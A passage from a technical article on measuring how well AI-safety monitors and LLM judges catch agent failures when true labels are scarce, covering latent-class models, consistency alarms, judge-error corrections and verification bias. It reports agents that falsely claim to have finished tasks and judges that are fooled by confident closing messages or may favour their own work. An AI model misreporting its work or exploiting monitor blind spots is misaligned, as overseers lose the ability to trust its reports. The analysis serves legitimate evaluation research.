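| C | 40% | 55% | 33% | 61% |

The errors that A and B share cause this. Of their covariance of 0.0059, 0.0029 comes from their ability to tell failures from harmless transcripts, 0.0020 from the 20 false alarms they share, and 0.0010 from their tendency to catch and miss the same failures. The formula attributes the whole covariance to accuracy. C has the opposite problem, because it tends to catch failures that A and B miss, which makes its overlaps with them smaller.

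If the monitors had made their mistakes independently, about 14 transcripts would have flags from A and B only. There are 36, of which 16 are failures. The model accounts for the surplus by giving each of the 36 a probability of more than 99% of being a failure.

The company couldn't discover the problem by checking the model's fit. With seven unknowns and seven free counts, the solution reproduces every count exactly. Pepe and Janes warn that this can happen with three tests whether or not independence holds.

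Rare failures would also make the estimates unreliable, even with perfect independence. Each overlap would contain only about 30 transcripts, so its size would vary considerably by chance. A would rank above C only about two times in three.

### Comparisons with true labels

Pepe and Janes could check the model because they had true labels for 666 results from each of three hearing tests. The model estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, when it was actually 42%, and greatly overestimated the accuracy of all three tests. Spencer describes a similar result for a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau, who asked 954 graduates in three ways whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade and compared the answers with university records.

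| Test or question | Estimated recall | True recall | Estimated false-alarm rate | True false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 84% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| Hearing test 2 | 76% | 63% | 13% | 36% |
| Hearing test 3 | 90% | 75% | 31% | 54% |
| Survey question 1 | 98% | 74% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Survey question 2 | 55% | 41% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Survey question 3 | 99% | 75% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

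The survey shows how such errors can arise. Suppose a quarter of the graduates with a bad grade were no more likely to report one than graduates without any. The model can't distinguish that quarter from the graduates without bad grades by their answers, so it puts them in the same class. Its recall estimates then describe how well the questions identify people who admit to bad grades, which is easier than identifying everyone who received one. Averaging the model's recall and false-alarm rate with weights of three to one gives 74%, 41% and 75% for the three questions, which matches their true recalls.

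Spencer generalises an argument that Uebersax made in 1988. The model's classes are the ones that best explain the tests' agreement, so they can differ from the true classes. If a test's result depends only on the model's class, its true recall is a weighted average of the model's recall and false-alarm rate for that test. For any test that does better than chance, this average can't exceed the model's recall, so the model's estimate of recall is either right or too high.

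This doesn't apply to C, because C's flags depend on more than the model's class. Among the transcripts that the model classifies as harmless, C flags a much larger share of the real failures than of the rest. The model therefore underestimates C's recall and overestimates A's and B's.

In both comparisons with true labels, the model ranked the tests correctly by recall, but the shared errors in these examples affected all the tests to a similar degree. The company's ranking is wrong because two of its monitors share errors that the third doesn't.

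Walter and Irwig used a statistical model to estimate how often three radiologists missed abnormalities in the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. One radiologist missed an estimated 36% of the abnormal X-rays, while the other two missed 24% and 25%. The first radiologist may have been less accurate, may have used different criteria, or may have looked worse because the other two made the same mistakes. The X-ray readings alone can't show which explanation is correct.

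### Models that allow shared errors

Several statistical models don't require conditional independence. A pairwise model lets two detectors agree more often than their accuracy would explain. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records*, which compares four algorithms, first fitted a model that assumed conditional independence, then allowed dependence between the algorithm based on diagnosis codes and two of the others. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, name two other common approaches. A Gaussian random-effects model gives each case a hidden difficulty that affects all the detectors. A finite-mixture model assumes some cases are so clear that every detector gets them right.

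It is hard to know which model to use. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that assuming the wrong kind of dependence between tests can bias the estimates of recall, specificity and prevalence. With only a few tests, measures of fit may not be enough to identify the right model.

The company's flags illustrate this. Suppose an analyst somehow learns that A and B share exactly 20 false alarms that C doesn't share, and assumes that the monitors are otherwise independent. The resulting model fits all eight counts exactly, as the fully independent model does, but gives different answers:

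| Assumption | Failures | A's recall | B's recall | C's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 75 | 93% | 86% | 40% |
| A and B share 20 false alarms | 50 | 93% | 86% | 60% |
| Truth | 100 | 60% | 50% | 55% |

Adding a correct fact moves C's estimated recall from 40% to 60% but makes the estimate of the number of failures less accurate. The ranking is still wrong because A and B also miss many of the same failures, and this model doesn't allow for that.

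Using more detectors helps, but perhaps not enough. With four, an analyst has six spare counts to test the independent model, although Walter and Irwig caution that the test may have little power and that a poor fit can have causes other than dependence between detectors. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article about diagnostic tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, summarises simulation studies of the random-effects and finite-mixture models. The two models gave substantially different estimates of accuracy, but were typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

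Some researchers consider these worries exaggerated. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between laboratory methods. It cites several investigations in which independence was a reasonable assumption or violating it did little harm. This may well be true of laboratory methods with different sources of error, but it seems much less likely to be true of monitors built on similar language models. The published version of Pepe and Janes' paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that analysts have to justify their assumptions partly from knowledge of how the tests produce their results.

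Another option is to make the detectors more independent. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) did this by training classifiers on separate data with separate features. The paper measures dependence as the share of cases with a given true label that two classifiers both get right, minus the share expected under independence. The classifiers scored around 0.01, compared with 0.24 for two identical classifiers that are 60% accurate. But when failures are rare, a low score isn't necessarily reassuring. A and B score only 0.002 on harmless transcripts, yet the false alarms behind that score account for a third of their covariance.

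A few true labels may help more than a better model. According to a National Institutes of Health summary, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that having true labels for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. The company would have to choose these cases carefully, because a random 5% of its transcripts would contain only about five failures.

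The company would learn more by reading ten of the 36 transcripts that only A and B flagged and ten of the 60 that only C flagged. If the independent model were right, nearly all of the first ten and almost none of the second ten would be failures. Accurate reviewers would instead find about four failures in each group, so the company would know in less than two hours that it can't trust the model's ranking.

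### What the counts can rule out

An evaluator can ask which error rates are possible rather than assume how detectors make mistakes. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) describes this as finding every evaluation of a group that is consistent with how its members agree and disagree.

This approach grew out of attempts to detect when independence fails. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) solves the independent model separately for each of the four trios in a group of four classifiers. If their errors are independent, the four solutions should agree. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) reports that a solution for a single trio estimated one class at 21% of the cases, when its true share was 40%. Correlated errors can sometimes be detected because they make the solution impossible, but the company's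 estimate of 75 failures is plausible, so this check would not detect them there.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) drops the independence assumption. The evaluator sets a standard, such as being right on at least 70% of the cases with each true label, and checks every possible combination of label counts. If no combination would let all the judges meet the standard, at least one of them must fall short.

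Corrada-Emmanuel tested this on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges decide which of two chatbot answers is better or declare a tie. The two judges were GPT-4 and the majority opinion of the benchmark's authors. The votes of other human experts served as the true labels for checking the result.

| Judge | Chose the first answer | Chose the second answer | Declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
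| GPT-4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Benchmark's authors | 4 | 18 | 3 |

These totals alone show that the judges can't both meet the 70% standard. The authors chose the first answer only four times, so if they chose it in at least 70% of the cases where it was better, there were at most five such cases. Likewise, GPT-4 chose the second answer ten times, so that answer was better in at most 14 cases, and the authors called three ties, so there were at most four real ties. This adds up to at most 23 cases, but there were 25.

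The expert votes confirm that both judges fell short. GPT-4 was right on 25% of the cases where the first answer was better, 64% of those where the second was better, and 57% of the ties. The authors were right on 50%, 86% and 14%, respectively.

Corrada-Emmanuel makes the stronger claim that the judges can't both be more than 50% right on every label, but the published counts don't support it. They are consistent with the first answer being better four times, the second being better 16 times, and the two tying five times. In that case, GPT-4 could have been right on 75%, 63% and 60% of these outcomes, respectively, and the authors on 100%, 100% and 60%. The example is also very small, as Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges, and it shows how the method works but doesn't establish that it makes AI systems safer.

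The company can apply the same reasoning to its monitors. Suppose it requires each monitor to have a recall and a precision of at least 80%. Each monitor flags 90 transcripts, so at least 72 of those would have to be failures. If A and C each caught at least 80% of the failures, they would both have caught at least 60% of them. Those failures would have to be among the 28 transcripts that both flagged, so there could be at most 46 failures in total. That is fewer than 72, so A and C cannot both meet the requirement. The same argument applies to B and C, which share 26 flags.

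So either C falls short of the standard, or both A and B do. In fact, all three monitors fall short, although the company might blame only C because it is outnumbered. Unlike the latent-class model, this argument is valid however strongly the monitors' errors are correlated.

The alarm can miss serious problems. If the company lowers the standard to 60%, the flags are consistent with all three monitors meeting it, so the alarm doesn't go off, even though B's true recall is 50% and C's is 55%. The alarm also can't detect errors that all the monitors share. Three copies of A would agree on all 10,000 transcripts, so they wouldn't trigger the alarm at any standard, even though each copy misses 40 failures. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the same is true when all the judges agree on a wrong answer.

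## Using a language model as the labeller

Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm can show that some of the company's monitors fall short, but not which transcripts are failures. A language model could label all 10,000 transcripts in a fraction of the 800 hours people would need. A model used this way is called a judge, and its verdict is used as the label. In Cecil and Freedman's study, by contrast, GPT-5 only helped to choose what the experts reviewed.

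*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains why using a language model as the labeller is appealing. Human annotation is slow and expensive, and disagreements between annotators make the results hard to reproduce when an evaluation has to run continuously. Older automatic metrics are cheap but capture meaning poorly. A language model seems to judge meaning better than those metrics while being faster and cheaper than human annotators.

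A language model used as a judge is itself a detector, with its own recall and false-alarm rate. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply informal fixes, such as combining the answers to several prompts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used a reference set of 54 code directories. Human experts scored 15, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. According to the paper, its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

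Sometimes a judge supplies the labels for both training and testing. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, trained hallucination detectors on labels from GPT-5 mini and scored them against labels from the same model. A detector trained this way can learn the judge's mistakes, and repeating them then raises its test score. GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels 95.3% of the time, but this was measured on a dataset outside the five used in the comparison. Fujikawa and Sato's new detector beat a close variant by an average of only 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUROC on the four short-answer datasets. Both learned from the same labels, so the comparison between them is probably fairer than one with a detector trained on something else. The researchers say independent human annotation would help show whether the gains are real.

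### Errors unrelated to the detectors

Suppose the company's judge correctly labels 80% of failures and mislabels 1% of harmless transcripts, and its mistakes don't depend on which monitors flagged a transcript. It labels 179 transcripts as failures, of which 80 are real. On average, the recalls of A, C and B appear to be 27%, 25% and 23%. The monitors are in the right order, but the gaps between them are smaller than the true gaps, as they were with the error-prone human reviewer.

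The same thing happens to AUROC. Let v be the share of the judge's failure labels that are correct, and w the share of its harmless labels that are correct. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

apparent AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (v + w − 1)

This follows from comparing a randomly drawn case labelled as a failure with one labelled as harmless. If both labels are right, the probability that the detector ranks the case labelled as a failure higher is its true AUROC. If both are wrong, the probability is one minus the true AUROC. If only one is wrong, the two cases belong to the same class, and the probability is one half. For the company's judge, v is 45% and w is 99.8%, so detectors with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 appear to have AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.63.

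*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes AUROC under such errors as "noisy but unbiased", and adds that scores can drift towards 0.5. The formula shows that the score is biased, but the bias preserves the ranking as long as the labels are better than chance.

A bad enough labeller can make every detector look useless. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four hallucination detectors on answers from two small language models. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.89. They scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, where an automatic labeller marked an answer correct if its words overlapped enough with a listed correct answer.

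Mittal and Mittal blame the labeller. It rated about 60% of the answers as correct, but the published accuracies they cite for models of this size are below 30%. They didn't relabel the answers, so this explanation is an inference, and the formula suggests that its plausibility depends on how accurate the models really were. If 30% of the answers were correct, and the labeller accepted all of those plus enough wrong ones to reach 60%, errors unrelated to the detectors' scores would halve each detector's distance from 0.5. Scores of 0.69 to 0.89 would then become about 0.60 to 0.70, which is still higher than what they observed. If only 10% were correct, the scores would fall to between 0.53 and 0.57, which is much closer to what they observed.

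The detectors may also really be worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Three of the four look for disagreement among repeated answers to the same question, and a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it every time. The TriviaQA scores are uncertain too, because the two models answered only 12 and 5 of their 200 questions correctly. Still, comparing the labeller's accuracy with published figures took little effort and exposed a serious problem.

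### Errors shared with a detector

Now suppose the company's judge runs on the same language model as monitor B. It still recognises 80% of failures and mislabels 1% of most harmless transcripts, but it also accepts half of B's 40 false alarms as failures. This raises the number of failure labels from 179 to 199:

| Monitor | True recall | Recall, judge with unrelated errors | Recall, judge that shares B's errors |
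|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 27% | 29% |
| B | 50% | 23% | 30% |
| C | 55% | 25% | 22% |

B moves from last place to first, and C drops to last. A also benefits, because it shares 20 of B's false alarms. Yet the judge's false-alarm rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%. If experts checked 500 random transcripts, they would find about five false alarms from the first judge and six from the second, so the company can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which judge it has.

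Santilli and colleagues found a shared error of this kind in tests of uncertainty scores, which should be high when a language model's answer is wrong. They compared eight scores using four language models, four question-answering datasets and seven automatic labellers, and found that the ranking of the scores changed with the labeller.

The main cause they identified is answer length. One common score multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each successive piece of its answer. Each probability is below 1, so long answers tend to look uncertain. Some labellers measure how closely the answer's words match a reference answer, and extra words lower the match. A long but correct answer can therefore look uncertain and also be labelled wrong, which the evaluation counts as a success for the score. Even a detector that only measured answer length did well with these labellers.

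When language models did the labelling, the length counters ranked last. Santilli and colleagues also had four people label each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed with these people more than any other labeller did. A judge can be a large improvement on counting words. But the researchers tested only question answering. They also warn that a judge's errors may be correlated with a detector's if the same language model is used for both, and they recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

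*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) measured how much a shared origin can raise a score. It used a public collection of MRI scans with outlines of the bones and discs of the neck. Radiologists had reviewed and revised the outlines for about 40% of the scans, and a model trained on those outlines had produced the rest.

Juni and colleagues trained one model on both kinds of outline and another only on the radiologist-reviewed ones. They then compared the first model's predictions for 76 new scans with the expert outlines and with the second model's predictions. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1. The first model scored 0.897 against the experts and 0.973 against the second model. The two models resembled each other more than either resembled the experts because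 they had learned from overlapping expert labels.

The choice of labels also changed the conclusion about fairness. The researchers ran 63 tests for differences in performance by sex, race and age. None were significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the model's labels. All 11 concerned age, so they are versions of one finding. Juni and colleagues explain that scores within each age group varied about four times less against the model's labels, which makes a small difference easier to detect. This may not be the whole explanation, because the difference between the best and worst age groups also shrank, from 2.7 Dice points to 0.6.

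The study scored only one system this way, so it doesn't show a change in ranking. But an eight-point bonus would be enough to reverse many rankings if a competing system trained on other data didn't get it.

### What a judge can't see in a transcript

A judge and a monitor may also make the same errors because both read the same misleading text. Advani's study of customer-service agents is useful here because its labels come from the benchmark's automatic check. The task was to find false successes, which are runs where the agent wrongly claims to have finished.

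Advani tested five language models as judges with five prompts, and also gave some of them the full task specification. None reached an AUROC above 0.65. A much simpler detector, trained on labelled runs to find words and word pairs associated with false success, reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When each flagged 5% of runs, the detector reportedly caught 51% of false successes and the best judge only 6%.

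This last comparison is probably misleading, because the detector and the judge seem to have been tested on sets with very different shares of false successes. That share equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall. At the 5% flag rate, the detector's precision (72%) and recall imply that about 7% of its test runs were false successes. The judge's precision (56%) and recall imply about 47%. The set that Advani built for testing judges has a similar mix, about 95 false successes to 105 real ones. Even a perfect judge that flagged 5% of runs in such a set could catch only about 11% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so the difference in AUROC is a fairer guide.

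The detector also had the advantage of being trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark. When it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67, only slightly above the best judge's 0.64.

The judges made mistakes because they tended to believe confident closing messages, which matters for anyone who wants to use them as labellers. Advani also measured how well the judges separated false successes from honest failures, in which the agent admits that it couldn't finish. The judges' AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, far worse than chance, because they thought the honest failures looked more like failures than the false successes did.

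Removing the closing messages didn't solve the problem. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, the judges saw only the agents' calls to other software and tended to treat a long series of calls as evidence of success. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54, while a detector trained on the same calls reached 0.95.

If the company used such a judge, the judge would label many false successes as harmless. These errors would do little harm to the measured score of a monitor that also relies on agents' claims, since it wouldn't have flagged those transcripts anyway. A monitor that compares the agent's claims with its actions would flag them, and the company would count its best detections as false alarms.

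### How similar language models' mistakes are

The obvious precaution is to choose a judge from a different company than the monitors' models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this helps but may not be enough. The study measures, across several hundred models, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Related models agreed more. Two Llama models, from versions 3.2 and 3.1, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong.

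Some apparently unrelated models were just as similar. One from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on over 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. This is a problem for evaluators, who would naturally choose the most accurate model as the judge and build their monitors on other strong models.

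These figures come largely from multiple-choice tests, where two models can pick the same wrong answer by chance. With three wrong options, two models that guessed at random and were both wrong would agree a third of the time, but the observed agreement is often far higher. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the vote couldn't identify which. A panel of judges can therefore still make shared mistakes.

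Judges may also favour their own work. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for shortcuts in solutions to hard science problems, such as guessing a formula and checking it instead of deriving it. GPT-5.2 found shortcuts in 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of other models'. This might be leniency, or GPT-5.2's solutions could have contained fewer shortcuts. Two other judges found shortcuts in only 21.6% of GPT-5.2's solutions, so GPT-5.2 judged its own work more strictly than they did.

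Ren and colleagues did not let models judge their own solutions. Their final judge is a panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which flags a solution if two of the three find a shortcut. When one of the three wrote the solution, it doesn't vote, and the other two must both find a shortcut for it to be flagged. This rule lowered the panel's agreement with human experts from 77.7% to 75.4%.

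The rule also makes it harder to flag the panel members' own solutions, because both remaining judges must agree, rather than two out of three. The researchers recognised this when they compared successive versions of the same model, and used a single outside judge for each family instead. Their main table, however, lists panel members alongside models that all three judges assessed.

### Correcting the judge's count

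If experts check some of the judge's labels, the company can estimate how often it is wrong and adjust for this. The standard formula comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The judge's failure labels come from two sources, the failures it recognises and the harmless cases it mislabels:

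observed rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

The company's first judge labels 1.79% of transcripts as failures. Its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 1%, so the corrected failure rate is (1.79 − 1)/(80 − 1), or 1%, which matches the true rate.

The correction works this well only because we know the judge's error rates exactly. If experts checked 500 harmless transcripts, they would find about five false alarms on average, but could easily find three or eight. Three would put the false-alarm rate at 0.6% and the estimated number of failures at about 150, while eight would put them at 1.6% and about 24. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore provides a confidence interval for the corrected estimate, and a way of dividing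 the expert labels between the two classes that makes the interval narrower. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate also becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a small number.

The formula can give impossible estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge that had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs in a test and mislabelled 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Whenever the judge labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula would have returned a negative number, so the researchers set the estimate to zero. No correction can recover defects when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with deployed agents in which this happened, although people confirmed 23 defects.

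Ren and colleagues' study shows how much can go wrong even with careful expert labels. They had specialists with PhDs label 300 solutions without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the 293 cases used to score the final panel, it recognised 63 of 103 shortcuts, or 61.2%, and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions, or 17%. Applying the formula to the panel's results for individual models gives:

| Model | Solutions flagged | Corrected rate of shortcuts |
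|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 12.3% | −10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.1% | −6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 17.7% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.7% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.3% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 98% |

Two of the rates are negative, so the panel can't have wrongly flagged 17% of those models' clean solutions. On easy textbook problems, it flagged only 2.2% of all solutions. Its error rates evidently depend on the problem and the solver, but the formula assumes constant error rates.

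Ren and colleagues say that all their reported rates are lower bounds, because the panel's misses outnumbered its false alarms. That was true in the expert-labelled sample, where 35% of the solutions contained shortcuts. But at the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses if fewer than about 30% of solutions contained shortcuts. The low rates reported for the best models could therefore be too high.

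The expert sample was also not random. The researchers included many solutions that an earlier version of the judge had flagged (107 of the 300) to get enough shortcuts to study. The panel probably flagged more solutions in this sample than it would have in a random one, which can distort both error rates.

The correction for the earlier judge was designed for this kind of sample. It uses the share of flagged solutions that experts confirmed and the share of unflagged solutions in which they found a shortcut. Neither share depends on how many solutions of each kind the experts read. In physics, experts confirmed 54% of the flagged solutions and found shortcuts in 17% of the unflagged ones. The judge had flagged about 13% of the three strongest models' physics solutions, so the corrected shortcut rate is 0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87%, or about 22%.

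### Prediction-powered inference

A random expert-labelled sample allows a correction that makes no assumption about how the judge errs. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. The company would:

1. Have the judge label all 10,000 transcripts and note the share it calls failures.
2. Have experts label a random sample of the same transcripts.
3. Subtract the experts' failure rate in the sample from the judge's rate in the same sample. This is the judge's average error.
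4. Subtract that error from the judge's rate for all 10,000.

In a random sample of 500 transcripts, experts would find about five failures and the judge about nine. The judge's rate is about 0.8 points too high, and subtracting this from 1.79% gives about 1%. This correction works whatever kinds of mistakes the judge makes, because the experts measure their combined effect on the transcripts that the company cares about.

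*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refinement called PPI++:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The analyst chooses the λ that gives the most precise estimate, so a poor judge gets little weight.

The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's labels and the experts'. If the judge has labelled far more cases than the experts have, each expert label is worth about 1/(1 − ρ²) expert labels used without a judge. For the company's first judge, ρ is 0.59, so 500 expert labels, which take about 42 hours, are worth about 770. That is useful, but a judge would need a correlation of 0.71 to double the value of the experts' work.

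Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a general limit in "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data" (2025), which *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) cites. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A judge that is much better than the system under test can save more, but such a judge may not exist for the newest and strongest models. The company is in a better position if its monitors are small, cheap models and it can afford a much stronger judge.

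### When the rate is right and the ranking is wrong

The company can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to each monitor's 90 flags to estimate its precision. The table does this for the judge whose errors are unrelated to the monitors and for the one that shares B's errors, using each judge's true overall error rates:

| Monitor | True precision | Unrelated errors, as labelled | Unrelated errors, corrected | Shares B's errors, as labelled | Shares B's errors, corrected |
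|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 54% | 67% | 65% | 80% |
| B | 56% | 45% | 56% | 67% | 83% |
| C | 61% | 49% | 61% | 49% | 61% |

The correction recovers every figure for the judge with unrelated errors. For the other judge, it raises A's and B's apparent precision even further, and B still comes first. Yet the same correction applied to all 10,000 transcripts gives a failure rate of exactly 1% with either judge, so a correct overall rate doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

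The formula subtracts the same number from every monitor's result and divides by the same number, so it can widen the differences between monitors but can't change their order. Ren and colleagues' models likewise keep their order in the corrected column of the earlier table.

A correction can change the order of the systems only if it uses separate error rates for each one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that evaluators can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. In Ren and colleagues' study, experts labelled solutions from three of the eleven models, so nobody measured the panel's error rates for the other eight. The panel also recognised 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% of those in chemistry. A model that took its shortcuts mostly in chemistry would therefore look more honest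 than one that took the same number mostly in mathematics.

The company would be safer correcting the comparison directly. A and B disagree on 60 transcripts, 30 that only A flagged and 30 that only B flagged. The judge that shares B's errors finds about 16 failures in A's group and 18 in B's, so it favours B. Experts then read a random 15 from each group. On average, they find ten failures in A's sample, where the judge found eight, and five in B's, where the judge found nine. Across all 30 transcripts in each group, the judge has therefore missed about four failures in A's and found about eight too many in B's. Correcting for this gives the true counts, 20 for A and 10 for B.

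The experts need two and a half hours for this, and would need five to read all 60 transcripts without a judge. With so few transcripts, the company might as well have the experts read them all, but it can't do that for the 9,820 transcripts that no monitor flagged.

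## Estimating the failures that no detector flagged

If reviewers read only the 120 transcripts that A or B flagged, and the company counts the other 9,880 as harmless, A's recall appears to be 86% instead of 60%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually verify a diagnosis only after a positive test, so they rarely discover the cases that the test missed.

The 30 failures outside the pool affect whether the company can rely on either A or B, but not the choice between them. Leaving the 9,880 unread transcripts out of the calculation doesn't correct A's recall, which still comes out as 60 out of 70 instead of 60 out of 100. It also makes A's false-alarm rate appear to be 60% instead of 0.3%, because A flagged 30 of the 50 harmless transcripts that reviewers read.

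### Weighting each reviewed case

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It sorts patients by test result, takes the share of verified patients in each group who have the disease, and applies that share to the unverified patients in the same group. An equivalent method gives each reviewed case a weight of one divided by its chance of review:

estimated failures = sum of 1 / (chance of review) over all the failures that reviewers found

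A's recall is then the part of this sum from failures A flagged, divided by the whole sum. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a medical example in which doctors verified 109 of 111 patients who had the same pair of test results. Each verified patient therefore counts as 111/109, or about 1.02 patients.

Suppose the company's reviewers read the whole pool of A and B and a random 500 of the 9,880 transcripts outside it. Each failure in the pool counts as one, because they were certain to read it. A transcript outside the pool had a 500/9,880 chance of being read, or about 5%, so each failure they find there counts as 19.8. On average, they find 1.5 failures outside the pool, which count as 30, and adding the failures in the pool gives an estimated total of 100.

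The correction works only if every case has some chance of review and that chance depends only on things the company has recorded, such as the flags. Among transcripts with the same flags, reviewers must not be more likely to read the failures. Suppose they skip the random sample and instead read 50 transcripts outside the pool because users complained about them, and ten turn out to be failures. If the company treats these 50 as a random sample, it counts each one as 198 transcripts and concludes that A and B missed nearly 2,000 failures. It should instead put the transcripts with complaints in their own group, count each of them once, and draw a random sample from the others.

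*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) shows how large the correction can be. One of its datasets covers diaphanography, a test for breast cancer that shines light through the breast. Only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy. Among those 88, the test's recall was 79%, but the Begg and Greenes correction lowered the estimate to 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 45%).

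The published rates imply that doctors biopsied about 50 of the roughly 830 patients who tested negative, and found seven cancers. After weighting, those seven count as about 114. But doctors probably chose patients they had another reason to suspect of having cancer, such as a lump. If so, cancer was less common among the patients they didn't biopsy, and the 29% estimate is too low.

Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, had even less information about missed cases. In their study, 403 men took three screening tests for prostate cancer, and doctors advised a biopsy for anyone with a positive result. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because software had detected a suspicious lesion on his scan. Correcting for the missing biopsies raised the estimated specificity of MRI from 51% to 79%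 but barely changed its estimated recall, from 87.5% to 87.9%.

The method applies one man's result to the other 220, so the stable recall isn't reassuring. His biopsy evidently found no significant cancer, since the corrected total was only about 18 cancers. If it had found one, the method would have counted all 221 men as having cancer, and MRI's recall would have been about 7%. Day and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires verifying some patients who were negative on every test, and they pass on the advice to choose these patients at random.

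### The cost of a random audit

A random audit is a review of cases drawn by chance, with known probabilities, including cases that nothing flagged. It meets the condition for weighting by design, but when failures are rare the results vary a lot. The table shows what the company might find in its random 500:

| Failures found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated total failures | A's estimated recall |
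|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 70 | 86% |
| 1 | 34% | 90 | 67% |
| 2 | 26% | 110 | 55% |
| 3 | 13% | 129 | 46% |
| 4 or more | 6% | 149 or more | 40% or less |

The estimated total is right on average, but the estimate from a single audit can be far off. In about one audit in five, reviewers spend 42 hours on the sample, find no failures, and end up with the same 86% they would have had without the audit.

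A sample with no failures still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. If a share p of the transcripts outside the pool are failures, the chance that 500 random ones contain none is about (1 − p)^500, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.6%, or 3/500. By the rule of three, if n random cases contain no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

For the company, a rate of 0.6% means up to 59 failures may remain outside the pool. With the 70 in the pool, the total would be 129, so A's recall could be as low as 47%. It can't be above 86%, because reviewers have already confirmed ten failures that A missed.

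If reviewers find failures in the sample, the limit is higher. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two. With one failure in the sample, up to 94 failures may lie outside the pool, and A's recall could be as low as 37%.

Reading 1,000 transcripts and finding no failures would lower the limit from 59 to 30. But the company is unlikely to get that result, because there are 30 failures outside the pool, and a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time.

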